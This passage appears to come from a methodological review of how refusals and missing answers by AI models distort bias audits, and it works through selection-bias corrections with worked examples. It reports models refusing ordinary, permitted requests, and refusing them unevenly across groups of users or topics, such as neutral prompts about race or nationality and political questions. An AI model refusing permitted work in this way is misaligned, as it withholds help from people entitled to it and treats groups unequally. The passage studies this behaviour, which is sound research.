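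Researchers have since found such differences for other kinds of users. In *Refusal as Silence*, Luo, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4V to classify the gender of people in images as male or female. The model refused more often when the prompt said the user was transgender or non-binary. Only the user's stated gender identity changed between prompts, so it must have caused the difference. But a binary view of gender is a more sensitive subject for some of these users than for others, so the result may not extend to requests unrelated to gender. The soft refusals that Haq and Saldías found in Gemma 3 12B, described earlier, are evidence that a user's stated race can matter even when the request is a neutral sentence fragment.

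Some cases don't clearly fit either description. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, requests to make the person in a photograph look gay received more refusals than requests to make them look straight. A refusal may prevent a caricature, but it may also imply that an ordinary identity is offensive. In Sharma and colleagues' study, the persona was neither the user nor the target of an attack. The refusals harmed nobody directly, but they removed answers for the young and less-educated women whose experiences the questionnaire was designed to capture. Researchers should therefore state who made the request, who it was about and what a good reply would have been before they interpret a difference.

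With political questions, a refusal withholds information from everyone who asks. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025, in 100 separate conversations each. When they asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% (ChatGLM) and 60.23% (BaiChuan) of the time, and the five non-Chinese models at most 2.8%. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and non-Chinese models. The gap between the two groups was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests that the Chinese models weren't simply less capable or more cautious in general.

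Pan and Xu consider government regulation a likely cause, though they note that an observational comparison can't prove it. The gap between the two sets of models is clearly large, but the exact rates are less precise than one might expect from 14,500 replies per model. DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time, with a margin of error of 0.8 points if all its replies are independent and 7.8 points if it always refuses some questions and never refuses the rest.

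Counting only errors would make BaiChuan look better than it is, because it refused the most but had one of the lowest rates of completely inaccurate responses among the Chinese models, 8.32% compared with about 22% for DeepSeek.

### Models and tasks with almost no refusals

Many current models rarely or never refuse the requests used in bias studies. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini refused none of the personas in Sharma and colleagues' study, and Gemini 3 Flash and Mistral Large refused none of the 6,720 requests that Amayuelas and colleagues sent to each. Excluding refusals changes nothing for such models, and the results above for Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen2-VL are little evidence of how they behave.

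However, a count of zero is weaker evidence of a low rate when the group is small. If a model refuses none of 40 personas, its true refusal rate for that group could plausibly be as high as 7%. If it refuses none of 627, the highest plausible rate is about 0.5%.

Refusal rates depend on the task as well as the model. In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), models never refused to write persuasive messages, but they refused some requests for political arguments, at different rates for the female and male versions. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) avoids refusals by using prompts that include a photograph of the supposed user but ask for something unrelated to the person, such as a story or an explanation of a term. No model refused any of these prompts, whereas earlier benchmarks that ask about the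 person in the picture met many refusals. This design removes the missing answers, but it also changes what is measured, from what a model says about a person to how it treats that person as a user.

Some recent image generators still refuse many requests. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests, compared with 0.3% for GPT Image 2. The rate for Nano Banana 2 was 44.0% on requests about race and 29.9% on those about religion. Some of the refused prompts were neutral, such as one about the social and cultural outlook of Persian people, which Nano Banana 2 refused on all three attempts. Nano Banana 2's average bias score therefore covers a different set of prompts from its competitors' scores, with fewer about race. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) reports that refusals were concentrated in particular topics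 and regions for some image generators, but finds no major concentration for GPT-Image.

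## Calculating the gap with and without the missing answers

Suppose an employer uses a model to decide which applicants to interview. Researchers test it with 1,000 applications, sending each one once with a name typical of group A and once with a name typical of group B. The model gives a verdict on 950 of the A versions and 700 of the B versions:

| | Group A | Group B | A minus B | B divided by A |
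|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 1,000 | | |
| Valid answers | 950 | 700 | | |
| Favourable answers | 570 | 434 | | |
| Rate among answers | 60.0% | 62.0% | −2.0 points | 1.03 |
| Rate over all requests | 57.0% | 43.4% | +13.6 points | 0.76 |

Group B leads among answers, but group A leads over all requests. Counting the non-answers lowers the ratio from 1.03 to 0.76, below the four-fifths (0.8) threshold used in US employment practice. If the requests were independent, the 95% interval for A minus B would run from −6.8 to 2.8 points among answers and from 9.3 to 17.9 over all requests. A study that excluded the non-answers would therefore report no clear difference instead of a large one.

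The two ratios differ only because the answer rates do:

ratio over all requests = ratio among answers × (B's answer rate / A's answer rate)

Here that is 1.033 × (0.70 / 0.95) = 0.761. When two groups have the same answer rate, the factor in parentheses is 1 and exclusion leaves the ratio unchanged.

If the employer's software drops every application without a "yes", the gap in interviews is 13.6 points. But neither calculation shows how the model would have answered for the 50 A versions and 300 B versions that it left unanswered. To estimate that, researchers have to assume that it would have given some answer.

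### Equal refusal rates can still mislead

As noted earlier, equal refusal rates don't rule out selection bias. Suppose that a model would approve 500 of 1,000 applicants in each group if it always answered, and that it refuses 200 requests in each. It declines to reject some people in group A, so all of A's refusals replace unfavourable answers. It declines to endorse some people in group B, so all of B's refusals replace favourable ones:

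| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable if the model always answered | 500 | 500 |
| Refusals | 200 | 200 |
| Favourable answers that remain | 500 | 300 |
| Rate among answers | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Rate over all requests | 50.0% | 30.0% |

Exclusion creates a 25-point gap between groups that the model would have approved equally often. Calculating the rate both ways does not reveal this, because the ratio of B to A is 0.6 in each case. The example is extreme, but a milder imbalance also creates a gap. If 80 of A's refusals and 120 of B's replaced favourable answers, the rates among answers would be 52.5% and 47.5%.

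Equal answer rates are reassuring under one further assumption, that the treatment may cause some results to be observed or cause some to go missing, but not both. Lee (2008) explains this assumption in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, a study of Job Corps, a US training programme whose evaluators randomly assigned eligible applicants to the programme or to a control group. In a bias test, for example, changing the name from B to A might turn some refusals into answers but would never turn an answer into a refusal. If that holds and the answer rates are equal, the model must have answered the same applications in both groups, so the comparison is fair for those applications.

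In the example above, the assumption fails because each group has refusals that the other lacks. Researchers who sent every application under both names can see this directly. Those who sent each application under only one name can compare the two groups' answered applications on recorded traits, such as experience or qualifications. If the names were assigned at random and these traits still differ by more than chance would explain, the model answered different kinds of application in each group. Similar traits are weaker evidence that the assumption holds, since the answered applications may differ in something nobody recorded.

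### Three kinds of missing data

Statisticians classify missing data with a scheme that Donald Rubin introduced in 1976. It depends on what influences the chance that a value is missing:

| Kind | What the chance of a non-answer depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Nothing related to the verdict | A server drops one request in 50 |
| Missing at random | Only features that the researchers recorded | The model refuses more applications that mention a criminal record, whatever its verdict would have been |
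| Missing not at random | The verdict itself, or unrecorded features that affect it | The model refuses when it would otherwise reject |

Answers are "missing at random" if, among requests with the same recorded features, those with and without an answer would have received favourable verdicts equally often. The name is misleading because the missing answers can still follow a strong pattern.

If answers are missing completely at random within each group, exclusion only makes the sample smaller. This holds even if the answer rates differ between the groups. If a faulty connection had randomly removed 5% of A's replies and 30% of B's, then 60.0% and 62.0% would still be sound estimates of how the model judges each group.

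If answers are missing at random, meaning that whether an answer is missing depends only on the application's recorded features, excluding them does not bias the rates among applications with the same features, but it can distort the overall rates. For example, if the model refuses to answer for many applications that mention a criminal record and would reject most of them, the remaining applications look better than the full set. This distorts the gap between groups if the model refuses to answer for such applications more often in one group.

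Exclusion can distort the result in either direction when answers are missing not at random. Lee points out that standard theories of employment rule out treating wages as missing at random, because people take a job only if it pays enough, so whether a wage appears in the data depends partly on the wage itself. Answers would be missing in the same way if a model refused in order to avoid giving bad news. The recorded answers can't distinguish this case from "missing at random", because the verdicts needed to tell them apart are the missing ones.

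Even then, exclusion changes the gap little if non-answers are rare. If 0.5% of answers are missing in each group, excluding them can't shift either group's rate by more than half a percentage point, or the gap by more than one point. The gap also stays the same if exclusion shifts both groups' rates by the same amount in the same direction, but researchers can't confirm that from the valid answers.

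### Selected cases and the dispute over police records

Excluding non-answers undermines a paired test if the names influence which applications the model answers. *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) examines the same problem in police data. It criticises studies that use records of police stops to test whether officers use more force against minorities. These records omit everyone whom officers saw but didn't stop. Some people in the records would have been stopped whatever their race, and others were stopped only because of it. The proportions of these two groups differ by race, and the records don't show who belongs to which group.

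This can reverse a result. Suppose officers see 1,000 white people and 1,000 people from a minority. In each group, 100 are committing assault and 400 are jaywalking. The officers stop everyone who commits assault, but they stop jaywalkers only from the minority. They use force in half of the assault stops and in 5% of the jaywalking stops. Among people stopped, the rate of force is 50% for white people (50 of 100) and 14% for the minority (70 of 500), which looks like bias against white people. Among everyone the officers saw, the rate is 5% for white people and 7% for the minority.

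Knox and colleagues show that the problem would remain even if the race of the person in each encounter were random. Controlling for time, place and recorded behaviour doesn't solve it either if something unrecorded, such as an officer's suspicion, affects both the stop and the use of force. They also show that researchers with counts of all encounters could estimate the overall effect of race, provided that race was random or they had controlled for everything else that differed. Force requires a stop, so the overall rate of force is the rate among stops multiplied by the rate of stops. For a language model, the same calculation is the rate among answers multiplied by the answer rate.

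Zhao, Keele and colleagues turned this into a correction for ratios in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing* (2020). They multiply the ratio among stops by a factor that compares the minority's share of stops with its share of encounters. In their illustration, a minority accounts for 80% of stops but 25% of encounters, so the factor is (0.8 / 0.2) / (0.25 / 0.75) = 12. Data on encounters are scarce, so they had to use population and police-contact surveys instead. Researchers testing a model know the number of requests because they chose it. For the employer, the factor is (700 / 950) / (1,000 / 1,000) = 0.737, which is the ratio of the answer rates.

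Zhao and colleagues also found that the true average effect among people who were stopped can have the opposite sign from the overall effect, even when race raises both the average chance of a stop and the average chance of force after one. A better estimate of the gap among selected cases therefore doesn't necessarily show the direction of the overall gap.

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, defend some uses of selected records. They consider a prosecutor deciding whether to charge people the police have arrested. The arrests may be discriminatory, but researchers can still test the prosecutor for discrimination by comparing arrested people whose files are alike. This works under a condition they call "subset ignorability": among arrested people with the same recorded facts, a person's actual race is unrelated to how the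 prosecutor would decide if the person were described as one race or the other. The condition would fail if, for example, prosecutors also read witness statements that the researchers lacked and that were more common in white people's cases.

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) replied in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* that the condition is far too demanding for studies of force. In the earlier example, officers stop everyone for assault but only minorities for jaywalking. Even if race were assigned at random, the condition would hold only if officers were as violent towards jaywalkers as towards people committing assault. If the groups also differed for other reasons, the errors would have to cancel exactly. Knox and colleagues accept that selection is harmless if race doesn't affect who is stopped, or if no unrecorded factor influences both the stop and the use of force,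 but they find neither plausible for police officers.

The two sides disagree more about which situations satisfy the condition than about the mathematics. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that discrimination in a later decision is hard to isolate when the same person also made the earlier one, as when an officer stops someone and then uses force. Researchers also do not need exact balance in practice, since a slight imbalance causes only a slight error.

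A language model's refusal is more like the officer's case, because one completion determines both whether the model answers and what it answers. A separate filter that blocks requests before the model receives them is more like the police making arrests for a prosecutor. Unlike the researchers in either police study, those testing a model can compare replies to applications that are identical except for the name, so other differences in content can't explain the gap.

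Some selection can remain because models don't always give the same reply to the same prompt. If a model sometimes approves an application but refuses to answer when it would otherwise have rejected it, the remaining answers are too favourable. Sending each version several times shows which applications receive a mixture of answers and refusals, but not what the model would have answered had it not refused.

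The direction of the error is also harder to predict for models. Knox and colleagues argue that police records understate bias against minorities, partly because they assume that force is at least as likely in stops officers would make regardless of race as in stops they make because of race. We have no similar assumption for refusals, which may replace either good or bad verdicts.

### Comparing the same applications

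If the model in the employer example answered the A version of every application whose B version it answered, there are 700 complete pairs. In those pairs, it approved 468 A versions (66.9%) and 434 B versions (62.0%). Group A therefore leads by 4.9 points on the same applications, although group B leads by 2.0 points when all valid answers are included.

The A versions explain the reversal. The model approved 66.9% of those in complete pairs but only 40.8% (102 of 250) of those whose B version it left unanswered. It had mostly declined weaker applications from group B, which made the remaining ones look good. B's apparent lead has two parts:

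62.0 − 60.0 = (66.9 − 60.0) + (62.0 − 66.9) = 6.9 − 4.9 = 2.0

The 6.9 points come from the stronger applications left in group B, and the −4.9 points come from less favourable verdicts on the same applications.

Vohra and Ravikiran found a similar error in their own audit, although refusals didn't cause it. They reran part of their hiring test with reworded instructions to check whether the wording mattered, but their schedule accidentally linked names to particular applications. Under the original wording, applications with Black names averaged a rating of 2.96 out of 5, compared with 3.39 for those with White names. In the main test, where every application appeared with every name, both averages were 3.18.

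The raw results for one rewording showed a difference of −0.32 points, as if the new wording had biased the models against Black applicants. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the groups on shared applications, the effect of the wording on the racial difference was −0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.06. They repeated the test with each group's names distributed equally across the applications and got 0.01.

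Refusals can leave the groups with applications of different quality, as a faulty schedule can. Researchers can check for this by scoring each group's remaining applications on a common scale, such as the model's verdict on a version without a name. If the average scores differ, the gap between the groups' rates among answers partly reflects the quality of the applications.

Restricting the analysis to complete pairs discards valid answers. The employer test had 1,650 valid answers, but the paired comparison uses only 1,400 of them, or 700 pairs, because 250 A versions have no answered twin. With 950 and 700 valid answers for the two versions, the number of complete pairs can range from 650 to 700, depending on how much the refusals overlap. The result also describes only the applications that the model answered under both names, which in this case are stronger than average.

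Excluding every résumé with a missing answer discards much more data when each résumé has more than two versions. With twelve versions, as in Keita and colleagues' study, and an independent 5% chance of a non-answer for each version, only 54% of the résumés would have all twelve answers. Researchers can keep more of the data by comparing two groups at a time, or by using a regression that gives each résumé its own baseline and can include incomplete sets. Each comparison may then use different résumés, so researchers should report how many it includes.

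### Worst-case bounds and trimming

Researchers can also calculate how much the missing answers could change the result. For the employer, group A's approval rate would be 57.0% if all 50 missing verdicts were unfavourable and 62.0% if all were favourable. Group B's would be between 43.4% and 73.4%. The gap, A minus B, is therefore between −16.4 points (57.0 − 73.4) and +18.6 points (62.0 − 43.4). Lee credits the economists Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski with the general method for experiments.

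These worst-case bounds require no assumption about why answers are missing. Their width equals the sum of the two non-answer rates, here 5% + 30% = 35 points, so researchers know how precise the result can be before they look at any verdict. The interval for the employer includes zero, so the data alone can't show which group the model would have favoured. The interval covers only uncertainty from missing answers, so researchers should widen it for sampling error, preferably by resampling whole applications.

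The method works for a "yes" or "no" and for a rating from 1 to 5, but a suggested salary has no obvious maximum. The bounds can also be too wide to be useful. More than 40% of the people in the Job Corps study had no job in the final week that Lee analysed, so their wages were missing. The bounds on the programme's effect on the logarithm of wages ran from −0.75 to 0.80, which is compatible with a large loss or a large gain. Most evaluations of job training avoid this problem by studying total earnings and counting people without a job as earning nothing. This is the counterpart of the rate over all requests, and it measures the effect on earnings rather than on wages.

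Lee's alternative, trimming, narrows the question to cases that would be observed either way. It assumes that the effect on being observed runs in only one direction. In the employer's case, this means the model would answer the A version of any application whose B version it answers. Of A's 950 answers, 700 must then belong to applications the model would answer under both names, and the other 250 to applications it would answer only for A.

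If the researchers don't know which 250 answers these are, they can calculate A's lowest and highest possible rates. If all 250 are favourable, removing them leaves 320 favourable answers out of 700, or 45.7%. If all 250 are among A's 380 unfavourable answers, removing them leaves 570 favourable answers out of 700, or 81.4%. Group B's rate on the same applications is 62.0%, so A minus B lies between −16.3 and +19.4 percentage points.

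Trimming gives no improvement here because it removes more than a quarter of A's answers. It helps most when many answers are missing but A and B have similar answer rates. Suppose instead that the model had answered 720 A versions, 432 of them favourably, while B's results stayed the same. The worst-case bounds would run from −30.2 to +27.8 points, but trimming would remove only 20 answers and give a range from −3.1 to −0.3. In the Job Corps data, wages were missing for about 54% of people at week 90, yet Lee's bounds on the programme's effect on wages were 4.2% and 4.3%.

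The narrow range depends on the assumption that the effect runs in one direction. Semenova (2020) shows in *Better Lee Bounds* that this assumption fails for Job Corps itself. Her method requires the assumption to hold only among people with the same recorded characteristics, so the direction can differ between people whose characteristics differ. For a model, the method would allow the name from group B to increase refusals for junior jobs and reduce them for senior ones.

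Researchers can drop the assumption if the two answer rates add up to more than 100%, as 95% and 70% do. At least 650 of the 1,000 applications would then receive an answer under both names. For the employer, the resulting bounds run from −25.2 to +28.6 points, wider than the worst-case bounds for all 1,000 applications.

Trimming is mainly useful when each application goes out under only one name. In a paired test, researchers can see which applications received both answers and calculate the difference directly. They should also count the pairs in which the model answered only the B version, because each one is evidence against the assumption.

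### Tipping points

Worst-case bounds give the same weight to likely and absurd possibilities. A tipping-point analysis calculates how favourable the missing answers would have to be to change the conclusion, so that readers can judge whether that is plausible.

If 60% of A's 50 missing answers would have been favourable, like its other answers, A's total would be 600. Group B already has 434, so it would need another 166 from its 300 missing answers, or 55.3%, to draw level. The tipping point changes with the assumption about A:

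| Share of A's missing answers that would be favourable | Share of B's needed for equal rates |
|---|---|
| 0% | 45.3% |
| 60% | 55.3% |
| 100% | 62.0% |

Researchers will therefore always find B level or ahead if they assume that its missing answers have the same 62.0% approval rate as its valid ones, but the paired data make this assumption doubtful. Of the 300 applications with missing B answers, the model answered the A versions of 250 and approved only 40.8% of those. For B to draw level, the model would have to judge many of the B versions more generously than the identical A versions, although it judged B versions less generously in the complete pairs.

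Researchers can calculate a tipping point for any threshold that matters. With A's total at 600, B needs 480 favourable answers to reach four-fifths of A's rate, so 46 of its 300 missing answers (15.3%) would have to be favourable. The ratio of 0.76 in the first table falls below the threshold because it counts every missing answer as unfavourable. That assumption is too pessimistic as an estimate of how the model would have judged these applicants if even one in six of B's missing answers would have been a "yes".

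### Weighting, imputation and doubly robust estimation

To obtain a single estimate instead of a range, researchers have to assume that the answers are missing at random given the features they recorded. Suppose they had classified half of the applications as strong and half as weak before the test:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Strong: answered out of 500 | 475 | 450 |
| Strong: favourable | 399 (84%) | 369 (82%) |
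| Weak: answered out of 500 | 475 | 250 |
| Weak: favourable | 171 (36%) | 65 (26%) |

Group A has the higher approval rate among both strong and weak applications. Group B has the higher rate overall only because strong applications make up 64% of its answers, compared with 50% of A's.

Weighting corrects this by counting each answer in inverse proportion to its chance of being present. The model answered 90% of B's strong applications, so each of those answers counts as 1 / 0.9, or 1.11. It answered half of the weak ones, so each of those counts as 2. The weighted total is 369 × 1.11 + 65 × 2 = 540 favourable answers per 1,000, or 54.0%. Group A's answers are already balanced, so its rate stays at 60.0%. The estimated gap is 6.0 points in A's favour.

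Imputation fills in the missing answers instead. Researchers predict that 82% of B's 50 missing strong applications and 26% of its 250 missing weak ones would have been favourable. Adding these 41 and 65 favourable answers to the existing 434 again gives 540. The two methods agree in this simple case but can differ when the estimates use many features. Weighting relies on a good model of which requests receive an answer, while imputation relies on a good model of the verdicts.

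Doubly robust estimation combines them. It starts with a prediction for every request and then uses the observed answers to correct the average prediction:

estimate = average of [prediction + (actual verdict − prediction) / chance of an answer]

A favourable verdict counts as 1 and an unfavourable one as 0. The average covers all requests, but the correction applies only to those with an answer. The method gives the right result, apart from chance error, if either the predictions or the estimated chances of getting an answer are right.

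Suppose researchers ignore quality and predict 62% for every B application, but use the correct answer chances. Their predictions would give 279 favourable answers among the 450 strong applications with an answer and 155 among the 250 weak ones. The actual numbers are 369 and 65, so the errors are +90 and −90. Dividing them by 0.9 and 0.5 gives +100 and −180, a net correction of −80 per 1,000 requests, which lowers the estimate from 62% to the correct 54%. If the predictions are right instead, the errors are zero within both kinds of application, and the estimate is correct even if the answer chances are wrong. If researchers ignore quality in both the predictions and the answer chances, the estimate stays at 62%.

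In *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation*, Zeng, Arbour and colleagues (2025) tested the method on 81,937 messages from 9,808 conversation trees. People had rated the messages for quality, creativity, humour and toxicity. The researchers removed some ratings so that they could compare each estimate with the true average. The confidence intervals calculated only from the remaining ratings did not contain the true averages, and the doubly robust estimates were closer. For humour, the doubly robust interval also did not contain the true average when the calculation assumed that messages were independent, but it did when the calculation allowed for similarities within a conversation.

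This shows what the method can do under favourable conditions. Zeng and colleagues removed ratings according to features they had recorded, so the data met the main assumption by design. They were also estimating missing human ratings, not what a model would have answered instead of refusing. Nobody can guarantee that recorded features explain a model's refusals. If the model refused the weakest of B's weak applications, the estimate of 54.0% is too high, and the method's double robustness doesn't correct it. Zeng and colleagues suggest calculating how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to influence both which answers are missing and the verdicts to change the conclusion.

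Filling in missing answers also can't correct wrong answers. In the voter-file study, Pipal and colleagues found that replacing missing race labels removed the bias due to selection but not the bias due to wrong labels.

All three methods also need some answers to every kind of request. If the model had answered only five of B's 500 weak applications, each of those answers would count as 100, and one different verdict would move B's overall rate by 10 points. Zeng and colleagues warn that the doubly robust estimator becomes unstable in such cases and suggest weights designed to balance the recorded features as a possible alternative. If the model had answered none of the weak applications, weighting could not account for them, and any imputed verdicts would be guesses based on the strong ones. The researchers could then estimate the gap for strong applications and report worst-case bounds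 for the rest.

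## What changed when studies calculated both ways

Researchers can measure how much error exclusion causes when a model's task is to recover a fact, because they can look the fact up. When a model refuses to judge a person, nobody can check what it would have answered. Pipal and colleagues could measure the error because the 19,998 North Carolina voters in their sample had reported their own race. Their study uses models to fill in a missing column of data and doesn't test whether a model prefers one group to another, but the arithmetic of excluding cases is the same in both settings.

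### A case where the truth is known

Researchers who lack data on race sometimes infer it from names and then compare the groups on another trait, such as age. In this sample, White voters averaged 54.4 years old and Black voters 50.1, a true gap of 4.29 years. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a usable label to only half of the voters. A researcher who used its labels and dropped the other voters would find a gap of 10.33 years, which is 6.04 years too large.

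Some of this error comes from wrong labels, and some comes from the fact that the labelled voters differ from the rest. Pipal and colleagues separate the two by calculating the gap a third way, using the voters' self-reported race but including only those whom Haiku labelled:

total error = (gap by Haiku's labels − true gap among labelled voters) + (true gap among labelled voters − true gap among all voters)

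The first bracket is misclassification and the second is selection. The quantity in the middle cancels, so the equation needs no assumptions. For the age gap, in years, it gives

6.04 = 1.65 + 4.39

Even if every label had been right, exclusion alone would have doubled the age gap, from 4.29 to 8.68 years. Haiku gave no label to 75% of Black voters. Those unlabelled voters averaged 51.5 years old, so the Black voters it did label must have averaged about 46. Weighting the labelled voters by race can't correct this, because the selection happens within each race.

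The effect depends on the type of non-answer. The table shows what happens to the true age gap when only one type is dropped:

| Voters dropped | Number | Mean age of Black voters dropped | Change in the age gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit refusals | 4,040 | 47.5 | −1.28 years |
| "Unknown" | 5,405 | 55.0 | +3.36 years |
| Labels outside the four categories | 224 | 43.9 | 0.00 years |
| All of them | 9,669 | 51.5 | +4.39 years |

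The separate changes don't have to add up to the total. Refusals and "Unknown" answers affect the gap in opposite directions, so a researcher who examined only the refusals would have expected exclusion to shrink it. The data don't show whether caution or uncertainty about the names caused either pattern.

The same missing labels distorted a political comparison much less. In the sample, 20.4% of White voters and 73.3% of Black voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 52.9 percentage points. Haiku's labels understated this gap by 19.1 points, but selection accounts for only 4.2 of those points. Whether Haiku labelled a Black voter was strongly related to the voter's age but only weakly to party, so the same exclusions can badly distort one result while barely affecting another.

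Selection distorted the simplest statistic most, the share of voters who are Black. The true share is 25%. Haiku left most White and Black voters unlabelled, but only 18.2% of Hispanic and 29.4% of Asian voters. These rates imply that Black voters made up about 12.8% of those it labelled. Wrong labels lowered the estimate further, to 9.7%, so selection explains about 12 of the 15 percentage points by which the estimate fell short.

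Pipal and colleagues also filled in the missing labels using pyethnicity, the conventional name classifier. The error in the age gap fell from 6.04 years to −0.11, with a 95% interval from −0.88 to 0.72. The error in the registration gap grew from 19.1 points to 26.2 because pyethnicity often mislabelled the voters whom Haiku had skipped. For this gap, the mislabelling added more error than was removed by including those voters.

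Exclusion also reversed a comparison between the two tools. Judged only by the labels it gave, Haiku led pyethnicity by almost 11 points. On the 9,088 voters whom both tools labelled, pyethnicity was right 90.0% of the time and Haiku 89.3%. Something similar happened in a test of inferring gender from 10,000 Chinese given names. Haiku matched the majority gender for 85.1% of the names it labelled, compared with 70.4% for Genderize.io, a service based on name frequencies. But Haiku labelled only 8.2% of the names, and on the 735 that both tools labelled, each scored 85.4%. Haiku's lead therefore came entirely from which names it labelled.

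### Refusals in scores for biased text

Studies of bias have no such record of the truth, so researchers can only compare results with and without the non-answers. Kashif and colleagues did this for their two sets of prompts about Americans and North Koreans, the neighbour and co-worker set and the housing and care set, each with 360 completions. Llama 3.1 8B produced all 154 refusals, and it refused prompts about North Koreans roughly twice as often as those about Americans.

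Kashif and colleagues first scored only the answers, as most studies do, and then scored the refusals too. The table gives the measured bias for North Koreans divided by that for Americans, so 1 means no difference:

| Scoring tool | Neighbour set, answers only | With refusals | Housing set, answers only | With refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-Lexicon (word list) | 2.16 | 1.95 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
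| Llama 3.1 as judge | 2.38 | 2.03 | 6.19 | 4.88 |
| Mistral as judge | 4.96 | 3.78 | none flagged | none flagged |
| HurtLex (word list) | 0.79 | 1.18 | 0.92 | 1.50 |

Counting the refusals lowered every ratio here except those for HurtLex, so the group that Llama refused more often appeared to be treated better. Two Gemma models that also served as judges flagged most completions of every kind, so their ratios stayed near 1 whether or not refusals were counted.

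A short calculation explains the pattern. If q is the share of a group's requests that the model refused, then

group's average score = (1 − q) × average for its answers + q × average for its refusals

Suppose that a tool flags 20% of the answers about each of two groups as biased, and that the model refuses 10% of requests about group A and 40% of those about group B. The result depends on how the tool treats a refusal:

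| Share of refusals flagged | Flagged overall, group A | Flagged overall, group B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 12% |
| 20%, as for answers | 20% | 20% |
| All | 28% | 52% |

The results for Bias-Lexicon and the Mistral judge followed almost the same pattern as in the first row. A polite refusal contains no biased words, so each one counted as an unbiased completion and lowered the average bias for North Koreans more than for Americans.

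This is the difference between the rate among answers and the rate over all requests, with biased text as the outcome. The models answered 137 of 180 neighbour prompts about North Koreans and 160 of 180 about Americans. If a tool flags no refusals, adding them to the calculation multiplies its ratio by 137/160, or 0.856. For the Mistral judge, that would give 4.25. The reported figure is 3.78 because the judge flagged one refusal. The published ratios fit only if it flagged 34 answers about North Koreans, 8 answers about Americans and one refusal about an American, since 34/9 is 3.78. The counts are so small that one completion moved the ratio by almost half a point, which is also why the 95% interval before the refusals were added is so wide, from 2.35 to 16.17.

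HurtLex scores appear to reflect the unequal refusals only because the lexicon wrongly matches "can". The scores are also adjusted for length, so short refusals scored high. Without the entry for "can", the ratios with refusals included are 0.77 and 0.97.

The Llama judge sometimes gave a better reason. It flagged 17 of the 154 refusals, and for 10 of those 17 it identified the refusal itself as the harm. But it applied the same reasoning to refusals of prompts about Americans. Combining several such judges doesn't help, because the sentence "I can't assist with that request" is the same whoever the prompt is about.

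Kashif and colleagues argue that tools that read one completion at a time can't detect a difference in refusal rates. That is true of any single score, but averages can still reveal the difference. The researchers themselves found the uneven refusals by comparing a refusal detector's results across groups, and that detector also reads one completion at a time. The difficulty is that a single bias score has to cover both what a completion contains and whether the model answered at all.

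Exclusion also changes which models the answers in these pooled ratios come from. In the neighbour set, Llama wrote 40 of the 160 remaining answers about Americans but only 17 of the 137 about North Koreans. If its answers were more or less biased than those of the other two models, the ratio would partly reflect differences between models instead of nationalities. A check that Kashif and colleagues ran to find out whether judges favour their own model family also addresses this. They recalculated the Llama judge's ratio without any completions from Llama. The two remaining models never refused, so each nationality had the same number of answers, and the ratio was 2.33 instead of 2.38. The mix of models therefore doesn't explain that result. It could matter more in the housing set, where Llama answered only 2 prompts about North Koreans and 27 about Americans.

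Kashif and colleagues also caution that prompts about North Koreans may trigger refusals because of international sanctions rather than any attitude to North Koreans. If so, the refusals would still be unequal and content scores would still not measure them, but it would be wrong to call them prejudice or to expect them for other nationalities. Repeating the test with two countries that are not under sanctions could show whether this explanation is right. The study covers three small models, only one of which refused, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

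### A judge that reads both completions

A tool can detect a one-sided refusal if it is given both completions together. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models with invented violations of international law. In one scenario, set in 2028, Russia's armed forces bomb an apartment building and kill 106 Ukrainian civilians. A second version swaps the two countries and changes nothing else. The models had to classify the act legally, rate its severity, or argue for one of the two sides.

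Claude Opus 4.5 compared the two completions in each pair and scored their inconsistency from 0 to 3 on each of five aspects, such as loaded language and the assignment of responsibility, for a total of 0 to 15. Refusing only one version counted as unequal treatment, but refusing both did not. The same rule applied when a model rejected the premise, for example by objecting that the events never happened or that one of the parties is not a state.

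The main results come from 600 pairs per model about countries in conflict or political tension. Abboud and colleagues recalculated the average score without pairs that contained a refusal, and again without pairs that contained a rejected premise:

| Model | All pairs | Without refusals | Without rejected premises | Pairs with one full refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.87 | 2.98 | 2.83 | 3.8% |
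| Gemma-4-31B | 2.95 | 2.97 | 2.95 | 0.0% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 3.78 | 3.78 | 3.75 | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.16 | 3.79 | 3.11 | 12.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.53 | 4.39 | 4.52 | 1.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 4.95 | 4.56 | 4.87 | 7.9% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 4.96 | 3.56 | 3.27 | 18.0% |

The two exclusions appear to have been applied separately rather than one after the other. GPT-OSS-20B originally scored 4.53, then 4.39 without refusals and 4.52 without rejected premises. The 4.52 would probably be further from the original score if it also left out refusals. The 3.27 for Qwen3.5-122B is therefore not its score after both exclusions.

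Qwen3.5-122B had the highest score of the seven models over all pairs and the third lowest without refusals. Each model refused different scenarios, so the remaining pairs differ from model to model, and Abboud and colleagues caution that these figures should be used only to compare each model with itself. The new ranking therefore isn't evidence that Qwen3.5-122B analyses conflicts more evenly than the four models it moved below. Its score fell from 4.96 to 3.56, which shows that much of its unequal treatment lay in whether it engaged with a scenario at all. Across all models, pairs with a one-sided refusal or rejected premise averaged 8.6.

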